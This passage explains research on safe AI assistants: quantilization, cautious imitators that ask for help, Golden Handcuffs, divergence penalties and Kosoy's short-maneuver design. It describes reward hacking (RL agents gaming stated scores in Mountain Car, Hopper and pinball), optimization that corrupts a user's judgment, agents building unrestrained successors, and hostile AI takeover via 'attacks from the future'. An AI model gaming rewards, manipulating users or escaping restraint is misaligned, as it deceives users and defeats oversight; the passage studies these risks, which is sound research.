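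This is suggestive evidence from a small experiment. Nobody counted silent teachers in real data, and the researchers discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because that agent had learned too little. They also say that current systems were too weak to show the exact failure the theorem describes. Kosoy's design is less exposed to this failure than their agent, because choosing the best of five random draws can make any course of action at most five times as likely, so one mistakenly given a probability of one in 22,000 would still be rare. The error grows more serious as the assistant optimizes harder.

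### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues recommend an imitator that errs in the other direction. It keeps every hypothesis about the person that remains reasonably probable, and gives each action the *lowest* probability it has under any of them. These lowest figures usually add up to less than 100 percent, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. With two hypotheses about the researcher and her blank page, the result might look like this:

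| Next step | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open last year's application | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Drift into e-mail | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| Write to the former colleague | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | 15% |

The imitator never overestimates the probability of any action as long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, and this condition can be made as likely as desired. A policy that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then also within that divergence of the person. For example, if the person would never submit an unfinished draft, the policy won't either.

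The sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite. The number of requests in the first T steps therefore grows no faster than T to the power of two-thirds, so requests become a shrinking share of all steps. But as the table shows, the imitator also loses the researcher's best option, the letter to the colleague, until there is enough evidence to discard hypothesis 2. Kosoy's design gets much of its benefit from such rare good choices, and plausible models of a person are most likely to disagree about them.

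The cautious imitator is also impossible to compute exactly, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical approximation they would trust where a catastrophe is possible.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Reasoning over complete hypotheses about the world quickly becomes too much work for a computer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a judgment of similarity instead. The learner faces a series of situations, each with some chance of catastrophe that depends on the learner's action. It never observes these chances and can learn only by asking a human mentor, who shows what she would do. The learner's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's.

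Their first result is that, even with a perfect mentor, a learner that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, given enough rounds. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many small sections and choose the safe action in each independently of the others, so the learner has to guess in every section where it has never asked. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the learner makes so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

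A guarantee is possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in ordinary, low-stakes conditions, and if an action she chose in one situation would be almost as safe in a similar one. The learner mostly follows a standard prediction method, but before acting it checks whether it has seen the mentor choose the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If it hasn't, it asks her. As the number of rounds grows, both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

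In this first model, the learner and the mentor face the same situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to a learner whose actions determine which situations it faces, so it may reach some that the mentor never would. In the long run, the learner earns nearly as much reward per round as a mentor who starts from the same point, and it gradually stops needing her help. The result covers infinitely many possible situations, which Kosoy's 2019 proof cannot.

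In exchange, this learner is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's assistant approaches the best possible performance. The mentor may take risks, however, because the learner is compared with her own record. This is closer to the Hippocratic principle, but the mentor must always respond to the same situation in the same way, which excludes a user who plays roulette on a whim one hour in a hundred.

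The number of requests depends heavily on how many features describe a situation. With n features, the bound on requests in T rounds grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 requests with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. A useful measure of similarity is also hard to find. Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry much the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure would have to treat them as very different. The learner only needs to recognize unfamiliar situations, but that is still difficult in work as varied as writing a grant application.

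### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a method that does not use a measure of similarity. The agent's actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes they could fall as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it believes that it could lose far more than it could gain by trying anything new. Whenever its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a trusted mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise, the agent maximizes expected reward, but it also hands over to a mentor at random intervals to learn what mentors can do.

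The safety guarantee covers events that a short computer program can recognize. If L is large enough given the length of that program, the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause such an event. This is because the agent has seen nothing that rules out a permanent reward of −L afterwards, which lowers the expected value of causing the event enough that a mentor takes over. The agent also learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor at all but a vanishing share of steps.

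A large L also helps with roulette. The agent's own policy can cause a simple event only after the event has already occurred enough times, and the required number rises with L, so surviving one round would not be enough. However, a mentor who gambled often would eventually remove this protection, because the occurrences would add up.

The agent hands control to its mentors both for safety and to learn from them. The expected total number of safety handovers is bounded, but the bound is proportional to L, which must double for every extra bit in the program that recognizes the event. Handovers for learning continue indefinitely at a falling rate. With the schedule in the proof and an agent that looks about ten steps ahead, mentors would still be in control nearly a fifth of the time around the millionth step.

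Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limits. The agent is not computable, and it avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, so it also avoids harmless achievements beyond any mentor's ability. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop that successor. The mentors also have to stay safe even in situations that the agent's earlier actions created.

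A month of the researcher's work provides perhaps 160 hours of behaviour to learn from, far too little for any of these learners to become self-sufficient if it starts with no knowledge of her. A practical assistant would have to start with a model trained on many other people and adapt it to her. It would have no record of her behaviour in most of the situations it met, and it would depend on the kind of imitator whose gaps Cohen and colleagues' agent learned to exploit.

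## Limiting how unlike the user the assistant may act

Even if the assistant could perfectly predict what the researcher would do in the next hour, it would need a rule for how far to depart from that. Copying her exactly would add nothing, but always taking the course likely to produce the most hopeful report would risk reward hacking, as in the traffic simulator.

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed quantilization, a rule that lies between copying people and optimizing. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that is meant to win money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. If the system looks for the most profitable strategy, it may find one that crashes the market. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the more profitable strategies that a person might use, and few of those would cause a crash.

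### Picking at random from the best fraction

The assistant needs a baseline probability and a score for each action, and a fraction φ between 0 and 1. It then takes three steps:

1. It lists the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. It goes down the list, adding up the baseline probabilities, until the total reaches φ. If the last action would take the total past φ, it counts only the part that fits.
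3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities it counted.

Suppose the researcher is midway through her month, and the assistant considers ten ways she might spend the next hour. One of them is corruption, a harmful option in which she pads the draft with impressive prose until she believes a weak case is strong.

| Course for the next hour | Her report afterwards | Probability alone | With φ = 20% | With φ = 5% |
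|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad the draft with impressive prose | 60% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Write to the former colleague | 38% | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| Study the funder's past awards | 36% | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| Sharpen the research question | 34% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Draft the budget | 32% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Revise the opening page | 31% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Check the references | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Reread last year's application | 29% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
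| Answer e-mail | 28% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Read the news | 27% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

If φ is 20 percent, the top four courses make up exactly that fraction, and each becomes five times as likely as when she works alone. If φ is 15 percent, the assistant counts only half of the probability of sharpening the research question.

Suppose also that her reports are accurate except after padding. Corruption counts as failure, so an hour of padding reduces her actual chance of success to zero.

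| φ | Average report | Risk of corruption | Average actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (researcher alone) | 30.8% | 1% | 30.2% |
| 20% | 36.6% | 5% | 33.6% |
| 10% | 39.2% | 10% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 42.4% | 20% | 30.4% |
| 1% | 60.0% | 100% | 0% |

The reports keep improving as φ shrinks, but the user's actual prospects are best when φ is around 20 percent and fall sharply once the assistant optimizes hard.

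In practice, the assistant can take the best of a few random draws instead of listing every possible course of action. With ten draws, no course can become more than ten times as likely, because its chance of appearing among ten draws is at most ten times its chance of appearing in one. This selection is slightly weaker than quantilization with φ at 10 percent, since the best of ten draws ranks on average at the 91st percentile, while a random choice from the top tenth averages the 95th. The number of draws grows in proportion to 1/φ, so strong selection soon takes a lot of computation.

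### The limit on harm

Let B(a) be the probability of action a under the baseline policy, and Q(a) its probability under quantilization. An action near the top of the list gets its baseline probability divided by φ. The action at the cut-off gets that much or less, and everything below gets zero. So for every action:

$$Q(a)\;\le\;\frac{B(a)}{\varphi}$$

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, and let C be its average when the user acts alone. Then:

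$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]\;=\;\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{B(a)}{\varphi}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{C}{\varphi}$$

A system that chooses from the top tenth of the baseline causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as the baseline, and one that chooses from the top hundredth causes at most a hundred times as much. This bound assumes only that harm is never negative. The designer does not have to know which actions are harmful, or even what kind of harm to look for, as long as the user causes little of it when she acts alone.

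The theorem can be applied to corruption by setting the cost to 1 if the user fails or is corrupted during the maneuver and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the probability of failure or corruption. If this probability is ε when the user acts alone, it is at most ε/φ with the assistant. For example, if the researcher has a 0.1 percent chance of failure or corruption in an hour alone and φ is 10 percent, the assistant can raise that chance to at most 1 percent. If φ is no larger than ε, the bound is at least 100 percent and therefore useless, so Kosoy wants φ to be many times larger than ε. How small ε can be depends on how short each maneuver is, and the added risk accumulates over many maneuvers.

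In the example, the risk reaches the limit because the harmful course has the highest score. If reading the news had been the harmful course, the quantilizer would never have chosen it.

The user may have a small chance of doing almost anything, but the researcher is so unlikely to break into the funder's computer that the chance would still be negligible if it were a thousand times higher. The same limit prevents the assistant from carrying out a brilliant plan that the researcher would almost never have thought of. Kosoy accepts this loss in exchange for safety.

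MIRI applies the same reasoning to a known objection to systems that aim only for a good enough result. Such a system might build a second system that maximizes, since a maximizer would be very effective at achieving that result. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the baseline assigns a tiny probability to building a maximizer.

Taylor also showed that no other rule offers a better guarantee. If a rule makes one action twenty times as likely as it is under the baseline, and all of the hidden cost lies in that action, the average cost will also be twenty times as high. So a rule that limits the worst case to 1/φ times the baseline cost must also limit every action to 1/φ times its baseline probability. Quantilization achieves the highest average score within this cap by raising the best actions to the cap and dropping the rest.

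This limit rules out some natural alternatives, such as adding a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score and letting the system take the single action with the highest total. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that such a system can do unlimited harm when there are very many possible actions. The researcher might write a particular letter, word for word, with a probability of one in a billion. A system that is certain to write that letter makes it a billion times as likely, even if the letter sounds human.

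In the example, also cutting off the very top of the list would remove the padding and keep the benefits. This is a good idea when there is reason to think that errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Without such a reason, it lowers the average score and leaves the worst case unchanged, because the harm may lie just below the new cut-off.

### When copying or optimizing is better

Carey works out when quantilization is the right choice. The paper divides the true value of an action into an explicit score and a hidden part that the score omits. The only information the system has about the hidden part is that it averages no worse than −k when the human demonstrators act. In other words, a teacher may leave something out of her instructions only if she shows it in her behaviour. Carey looks for the strategy with the best worst case, which depends on how good or bad the hidden part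 can be.

| Hidden part of the value | Best strategy | Value it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount of harm, no benefit | Quantilization, with a suitable φ | Average score of the top fraction − k/φ |
| Any amount of benefit, harm of at most c | Copying or full optimization, whichever guarantees more | Average score when copying − k, or highest score − c |
| Any amount of either | Copying | Average score when copying − k |

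The grant example belongs in the top row. Padding makes the report 60 points too high, and the researcher does it 1 percent of the time, so k is 0.6 points. With φ at 10 percent, the guarantee is 39.2 − 6 = 33.2 percent, which matches her actual chance in the earlier table.

Hidden benefits are a problem because a quantilizer does some things less often than the user would. Answering e-mail has a low score, so the quantilizer in the example never does it. But an e-mail might announce that the funder has moved the deadline forward. If reading e-mail is worth more than the reports show, the quantilizer loses that value without doing anything unusual.

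Carey extends the guarantee to hidden benefits of limited size. If the true value can exceed the score by up to b, the guarantee drops by a further b(1−φ)/φ. With φ at 10 percent, each point by which the user might underrate a course of action lowers the guarantee by nine points. Kosoy's assistant uses probabilities of success, so both the harm and the benefit are limited, but nine points is still a lot on a hundred-point scale. The guarantee is most useful if the user's errors are mostly overestimates.

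Copying can be the best choice even when there are no hidden benefits. A smaller φ raises the average score but also raises k/φ. If all the courses score about the same, the assistant takes on extra risk for almost no gain. If the only way to score well is to do something harmful, the assistant should not select for the score at all. If k is zero, it can safely take the best course that the user might ever take. Quantilization is worthwhile when some reasonably common courses are clearly better than the rest.

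### Early tests in simulated games

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments whose stated score differed from the true goal.

In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line as quickly as possible, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to keep moving forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the score was the ordinary game score, but the true goal also penalized the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers so that it bounces there indefinitely.

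For the baseline, people made 901 attempts at Mountain Car, about 3,800 at Hopper and 380 at pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked these attempts by the stated score and trained a neural network to copy only the top fraction. He compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the attempts and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the stated score.

The reinforcement learner gamed the score in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learner on the true goal every time, but they did not always beat plain copying. In Hopper, a quantilizer that copied the top 1 percent did substantially better than one that copied everything, but larger fractions made little difference. In the other two environments, the quantilizers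 did somewhat worse than plain copying.

These results do not follow the theory closely. Pinball was the only game with a guarantee, because its hidden part could only be harmful, but the quantilizers did best in Hopper. This is probably because leaning forward was correlated with better performance among the human players, so their most tilted runs were also good ones. Small samples may have hurt the results in pinball, where the top 1 percent of 380 games is about four games. The paper is also inconsistent about which fractions it tested. The text gives a range of 12.5 to 50 percent, but the results caption goes down to 1 percent.

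The experiments show that selecting from human behaviour can prevent the crudest kinds of gaming, but they offer little evidence that it performs better than the humans do. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in December 2024, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### From one choice to a sequence

Taylor's theorem treats the whole hour as one choice. But an hour at a keyboard consists of thousands of smaller decisions, with far too many possible sequences to rank. Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) completed a version of quantilization that accounts for this structure.

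The setting is a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of situations, called states, in which each action leads to other states with known probabilities. Each state has a known reward and may also have a hidden penalty. The assistant knows only that these penalties average at most 1 when the user acts alone, and it plans for the worst penalties consistent with that limit.

The worst case puts the whole penalty on the one state whose share of time the assistant has increased the most. If the researcher alone would spend 2 percent of the month corresponding with her colleague, and with the assistant this would be 10 percent, the ratio for that state is 5. The assistant therefore chooses the policy that maximizes:

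$$\text{average reward}\;-\;\kappa\cdot\max_{s}\frac{\text{share of time in state } s \text{ with the assistant}}{\text{share of time in state } s \text{ alone}}$$

Here κ determines how much weight the assistant gives the hidden penalty, and earlier times count for more than later ones. Only the largest ratio matters, so once the assistant has made one state five times as common, it can do the same for other good states without further penalty. Similarly, an ordinary quantilizer raises the probability of every action in its top fraction by the same factor.

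Kosoy shows that a linear program can find the best policy. The program solves for the share of time that the assistant spends in each state taking each action. These shares must add up to one, be consistent with the transitions between states, and be zero for any state that the user would never reach alone. The program finds the shares with the highest guaranteed value. In each state, the policy then takes each action in proportion to its share of the time spent there.

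Computers can solve such programs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so quantilization over sequences is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. In both, the assistant can base each decision on the current state alone. But under quantilization it generally has to choose its actions with some randomness, because always taking the same action might make some state far too common.

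Kosoy's result shows that the calculation is feasible when the assistant has a complete list of states and knows how they lead to one another. However, a month of office work has far too many possible states to list, and the assistant has to learn how they are connected.

### Other ways to measure distance

The KL penalty used in training language models does not cap how much more likely each action can become. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio Q/B over the system's actions. The logarithm shrinks large ratios, so a system can make a few rare actions vastly more common with only a modest penalty. Chi-squared divergence lies between a cap and KL divergence. It averages (Q/B − 1)² over the baseline, so it penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL divergence.

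A quantilizer with φ at 10 percent multiplies probabilities by at most 10 and has a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats. The table compares the three measures by giving the highest probability that a harmful event could reach if a designer imposed only one of these values as a limit.

| Probability when the user acts alone | Ratio of at most 10 | Chi-squared of at most 9 | KL of at most 2.3 nats |
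|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |

The choice of measure matters more for rarer events. Under the KL limit, the assistant could do something once every five hours that the user would do once in a million hours.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of true value and error. It proves that a KL penalty can be useless when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in, say, a normal distribution. A policy can then reach any average measured reward, however high, while its KL divergence from the baseline stays arbitrarily close to zero and its true value is no higher than the baseline's.

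For example, suppose the error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t². A system that produces an error above 10,000 once in every thousand attempts gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. If it instead produces an error above a million once in every 100,000 attempts, it gains at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. In both cases, the system behaves normally almost all the time and gains the reward from extremely rare, vastly overrated actions.

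Heavy-tailed errors affect quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among actions whose reward is above some threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to that of the baseline as the threshold rises, because the highest scores are almost all due to error. Taylor's limit on harm still holds, but strong selection no longer brings any benefit. If the errors are light-tailed enough and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold can make the average true value arbitrarily high. Both results assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice.

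They also tested two reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. On 16,000 ordinary texts, the scores of the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normally distributed and so light-tailed. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random text were ambiguous, while the smaller model's scores on random text also looked roughly normal. A search for text that Starling scored far too highly found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best example 1 percent of the time would have required a divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Both models were small even in 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

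Kwa and colleagues recommend a reward that is light-tailed or has an upper limit. Kosoy's assistant meets this condition because a timeline report consists of probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 percent. This upper limit rules out extreme errors but does not make a KL limit safe. As the table shows, a KL limit could still let a corruption risk of 1 in 10,000 rise to 32 percent, and the assistant would have a reason to increase the risk if a corrupted report would be close to 100 percent.

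### Comparing situations as well as actions

Laidlaw and colleagues propose using chi-squared divergence to limit how far a system departs from baseline behaviour. They start from the correlation between the proxy and the true goal under baseline behaviour, r, where r is 1 for a perfect proxy and close to 0 for an almost unrelated one. They then prove a lower bound on how much the true goal improves when a system optimizes the proxy and stays close to the baseline.

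A bound of this kind takes only a few steps to derive. One part of the true goal follows the proxy, and the rest is unrelated to it under the baseline. Chi-squared divergence limits how far the average of any quantity can move. If the divergence is χ², the average can shift by at most √χ² standard deviations. In the worst case, the unrelated part shifts as far as it can in the wrong direction. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the baseline:

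$$\text{gain in true goal}\;\ge\; r\cdot(\text{gain in proxy})\;-\;\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the unrelated part can lower the true goal by at most 0.6 standard deviations. A system that raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations is then certain to improve the true goal by at least 0.12. A better proxy allows a looser limit. But the limit also keeps the proxy's average from shifting by more than √χ² standard deviations, so this bound can guarantee an improvement only if r is above about 0.71. The designer also has to estimate r without being able to measure the true goal directly. Taylor's theorem doesn't assume any correlation, but it requires that the user's own conduct cause little hidden harm.

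Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the limit to occupancy measures, which record how much time each policy spends in each situation and which actions it takes there. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. If the assistant submits the grant application on the third day, that is one unusual click among many thousands of keystrokes, so the average difference in actions over the month barely changes. But the researcher then spends the rest of the month in a situation she would hardly ever have been in so early, and a comparison of occupancy measures includes all of that time. Kosoy's 2018 rule also compares shares of time, but it limits the largest ratio between them.

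Realistic environments have too many possible situations to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence with a second neural network, which learns to tell the system's behaviour from the baseline's. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the training of a language model. In all four, limiting the difference in occupancy measures led to better results on the true goal. In some cases, they struggled to find a strength for the usual action-based penalty that prevented reward hacking but still allowed real improvement over the baseline. Chi-squared divergence tended to be less sensitive than KL divergence to the strength of the penalty, and it often gave better results.

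## Why each departure is short

Quantilization limits the risk of failure or corruption during a maneuver to ε/φ, where ε is the user's risk when she acts alone. This is reassuring only if ε is small. ε may be tiny over an afternoon, but it is seldom small over a whole project, because people mostly want help with things they would probably fail at by themselves.

On many hard tasks, the user expects to fail eventually but not soon, and Kosoy's central step relies on this. The assistant therefore chooses only among ways to spend the next hour or day, not among whole projects.

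### A whole month compared with a single day

Suppose the researcher is applying to a more competitive funder and gives herself a 20 percent chance of success. She then forecasts an 80 percent chance of failure, which includes corruption, by the end of the month. If the assistant selected among whole months, ε would be 80 percent, and the bound ε/φ would rule out nothing for any φ up to 80 percent because it would be at least 100 percent.

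Selecting months by her final report could leave her worse off than working alone. Suppose her possible months alone end in three ways. In 20 percent she wins the grant, in 70 percent she knows she has lost it, and in 10 percent she has lost it but believes she has won, perhaps because of a forged letter. The assistant can discard the 70 percent in which she reports failure, but it can't tell real wins from forgeries. If forged letters make her slightly more confident than real ones, she has lost the grant in all of her most hopeful 10 percent of months. With φ at 10 percent, the assistant would reduce her chance of winning from 20 percent to zero while her reported confidence rose to nearly 100 percent. She couldn't see this risk in her forecast, because its 80 percent chance of failure includes both the losses she would know about and those she would mistake for wins.

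On a single day in the second week, by contrast, very little can ruin the application for good, because the deadline is still some way off and the funder's decision comes later still. She might put her chance of failing that day at 0.1 percent. With φ at 10 percent, the risk of corruption is then at most 1 percent if she is well calibrated, so when she says in the evening that her prospects have improved, there is little chance that anything has corrupted her judgment.

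Her evening report covers the rest of the month, so the assistant gets some long-range guidance without having to optimize over a long period itself.

### When a gain is certain

The assistant can work out in advance whether a maneuver is worth the risk. Let v be the user's present chance of success if she works alone, and let M(φ) be the average report she would give after the most hopeful fraction φ of the ways she might spend the day. If nothing corrupts her, her report is her true chance. If something does, her true chance is zero, so the report overstates it by at most 100 points. Corruption has a probability of at most ε/φ, which gives:

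$$\text{true chance after the maneuver}\;\ge\;M(\varphi)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\varphi}$$

The assistant is certain to improve the average outcome whenever the right-hand side is greater than v. If no value of φ makes the right-hand side greater than v, the assistant should delegate.

Suppose the researcher's report after one day would range evenly from 10 to 30 percent, depending on how she spent the day. The average is 20 percent, the same as her present figure, as it should be for a calibrated forecaster. If she expected her forecast to rise, she should already have raised it. The top fraction φ of this range averages 30 − 10φ percent.

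| ε | φ | Average report in the top φ | Largest possible loss, ε/φ | Guaranteed chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 29% | 1 point | 28% |
| 1% | 10% | 29% | 10 points | 19% |
| 1% | 32% | 26.8% | 3.1 points | 23.7% |
| 2.5% | 50% | 25% | 5 points | 20% |

When the daily risk is 0.1 percent, the assistant can select strongly and is sure to raise her chance from 20 to at least 28 percent. When the risk is 1 percent, the same φ could leave her worse off, so the assistant has to select more gently. At 2.5 percent, the best it can do is leave her chance unchanged.

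The same calculation works for any report spread evenly over w points on either side of the present figure. The best φ is √(ε/w), and the guaranteed gain is w − 2√(wε), which is positive only if ε is less than a quarter of w. Kosoy gives no figures in the post and claims only that the assistant can find parameters that guarantee an improvement.

The condition is stricter than necessary in this example. It allows for a corrupted report of 100 percent, but no report here exceeds 30 percent. If the assistant could rely on that, it would count each case of corruption as only 30 points and could tolerate a daily risk of up to about 8 percent.

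However, the spread in her reports has to come from her own choices. If her forecast moves between 10 and 30 percent mainly because of news from the funder, all her possible courses of action would lead to about the same average report. The assistant would gain little by selecting among them, and any risk would outweigh that gain.

### How short is short enough

Shortening a maneuver reduces both the risk and the possible gain, so it helps only if the risk falls faster. There is some reason to expect this, because successive changes in a calibrated forecast are uncorrelated. The typical size of the total change therefore grows with the square root of time, as in a random walk, while a steady risk accumulates roughly in proportion to time. Halving the length of a maneuver roughly halves the risk but reduces the spread of reports by only about 30 percent.

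Suppose the researcher's 80 percent risk of failure built up at a steady rate over 20 working days. The risk would be about 7.7 percent a day, three times what the condition allows. Over half an hour, it would be about 0.5 percent. The spread would shrink from 10 points on either side to about 2.5, so the condition would allow a risk of about 0.6 percent. The assistant could then guarantee a gain, but only of about a quarter of a point.

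The design therefore works much better when failure comes late, as it does with a grant application. It works worst just before a deadline. If there is a 15 percent chance on the last day that the researcher will miss the deadline, the assistant has to leave most of that day's work to her, even though she probably wants help most then.

Each departure also has to last long enough for the user to notice whether it helped. A single keystroke rarely changes a user's view of her prospects, and writing to the former colleague may look like a waste of half an hour until the colleague answers.

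### Why she forecasts as if she will be alone

If the assistant makes one maneuver after another, the user never carries on alone, so each timeline report describes a future that won't happen. Estimating her chances with the assistant's continued help might seem better.

But she knows from experience how her own work tends to go, whereas she would have to guess what the assistant will do. Forecasts that assumed its help would also favour maneuvers that leave the application so that only the assistant could finish it, and she would then lose a great deal by switching it off.

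The forecast of working alone is also enough to show that the whole series of maneuvers helps. Let v₀ be her chance of success alone at the start, v₁ her chance alone after the first maneuver, and so on. At the end, vₙ is 1 if she has succeeded and 0 if she has failed, so its average is her actual chance of success with the assistant. The total change is the sum of the separate changes:

$$\mathbb{E}[v_n]-v_0\;=\;\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{E}\big[v_{k+1}-v_k\big]$$

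Each term is the difference between her chance of winning the grant if she works alone after one maneuver and her chance if she works alone from the start of that maneuver. If three maneuvers raise this chance by an average of 3, 2 and 4 percentage points and she then finishes alone, her chance goes from 20 to 29 percent. If every term is at least zero, the whole series is at least as good as no help. In reinforcement learning, this is the performance difference lemma, and each term is the *advantage* of a choice over the baseline policy.

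*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses the lemma to keep a robot safe while it learns. The robot has a backup policy, such as braking, that is reasonably safe from the starting position. Whenever the learning program proposes an action, the system estimates how much more likely an accident would be if the robot took that action and then switched to the backup policy than if it switched immediately. If the extra risk exceeds a threshold, the backup takes over. With a threshold of zero and exact estimates, the robot is no more likely to have an accident than under the backup policy alone.

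The rule has to judge an action's risk relative to the alternative. A rule that blocked every action with a high absolute risk would stop the robot from acting whenever it was already in trouble. Wagener and colleagues' rule instead stops intervening once the backup is no safer than the proposed action. Similarly, if a researcher has an 80 percent chance of failure, an assistant that refused to do anything so likely to fail could never help her.

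Small allowances for extra risk add up, though. If the system lets each action add 0.1 points of risk and looks about 100 steps ahead, the guarantee weakens by about 10 points. Errors in the risk estimates have a similar effect.

Wagener and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots. One earned rewards for following a circle at high speed but had to stay in an area smaller than the circle. The other, a running robot called Half-Cheetah, earned rewards for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a set height range. During training, Half-Cheetah broke its safety rule orders of magnitude less often than robots trained with standard methods. After training, it performed about as well as a robot trained with a leading alternative.

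One variant of the rule for Half-Cheetah used only a simple prediction of the robot's height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the robot was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the backup. They think this is because the rule sometimes blocked every available action, so the robot never learned a safe alternative. Variants that predicted several steps ahead produced robots that stayed safe, so checking only the immediate result of a short action is not enough. Kosoy's design avoids this problem because the user's report covers the rest of the task, but it depends on the user being able to see that far ahead.

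Using the baseline for comparison can also rule out useful work that the person couldn't finish alone. Suppose the assistant could write an excellent joint proposal with a Japanese laboratory, but the researcher speaks no Japanese and couldn't complete it herself. After the first day, she would have half a proposal she couldn't use, so her report would fall and the assistant would never start. Wagener and colleagues' bound on lost performance has a similar term, which grows with the probability that the best policy would trigger the backup.

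### Limited foresight and robustness

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a more general case for short-term aims in the Arbital essay *Act based agents*. An act-based agent does what its user wants done now as a step towards her goals, and doesn't pursue a long-term goal of its own. Christiano mainly argues that such an agent can tolerate large errors in its model of the user. Even a very rough model can predict that she doesn't want the agent to kill her, wouldn't approve of it and wouldn't take such an action herself. A system with a slightly wrong long-term goal has no similar protection, since it may pursue that goal for years.

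He pictures the right behaviour inside a large crater of good-enough behaviours. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will, for example, ask the user what she wants and avoid manipulating her, which should bring it closer to the right behaviour over time. The argument is plausible for gross harm such as killing the user, but less so for subtle manipulation, which a rough model might not detect.

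An act-based agent is limited by its user's foresight. If people can't understand how an action would help them, the agent doesn't take it. Christiano thinks users could keep up by consulting other AI systems, taking a few days over a decision that a machine makes in seconds, or delegating to people they trust. He regards this as a temporary arrangement that might last until society is ten or a hundred times more capable.

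Christiano also admits that he doesn't know what makes a preference short-term in the relevant sense. A chess player may prefer to castle, to keep her bishop, to win the game, or to win respect for her research team, and it is unclear at which of these levels the robustness ends. There is a partial answer for Kosoy's design, in which a maneuver is short enough if the user's chance of failing during it is small compared with the possible gain.

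### Attacks from the future

Kosoy also distrusts long forecasts because they are open to an "attack from the future". Several alignment proposals have an AI system predict what a person would write after thinking about a problem for a very long time. But a long enough forecast may include futures in which a hostile AI has taken over and is writing the answer itself. A system that acted on this prediction would be following the hostile AI's instructions before that AI existed.

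The prediction could be self-fulfilling if the instructions help create the hostile AI. Designers could avoid that by having the system predict what would happen if nobody acted on its forecast. This wouldn't help against a hostile AI somebody else builds for unrelated reasons.

Kosoy raised the problem around 2019 for an earlier design, in which the assistant asks the user about her beliefs, but it also applies to the timeline loop. Suppose a hostile AI has a 1 percent chance each year of gaining control of the user's reports. It would control about 1 percent of the reports in a one-year forecast. If the AI made those reports extremely hopeful, an assistant choosing from the top 10 percent could make that future ten times as likely. Over one hour, the chance is about one in 900,000, and the same selection could raise it only to about one in 90,000.

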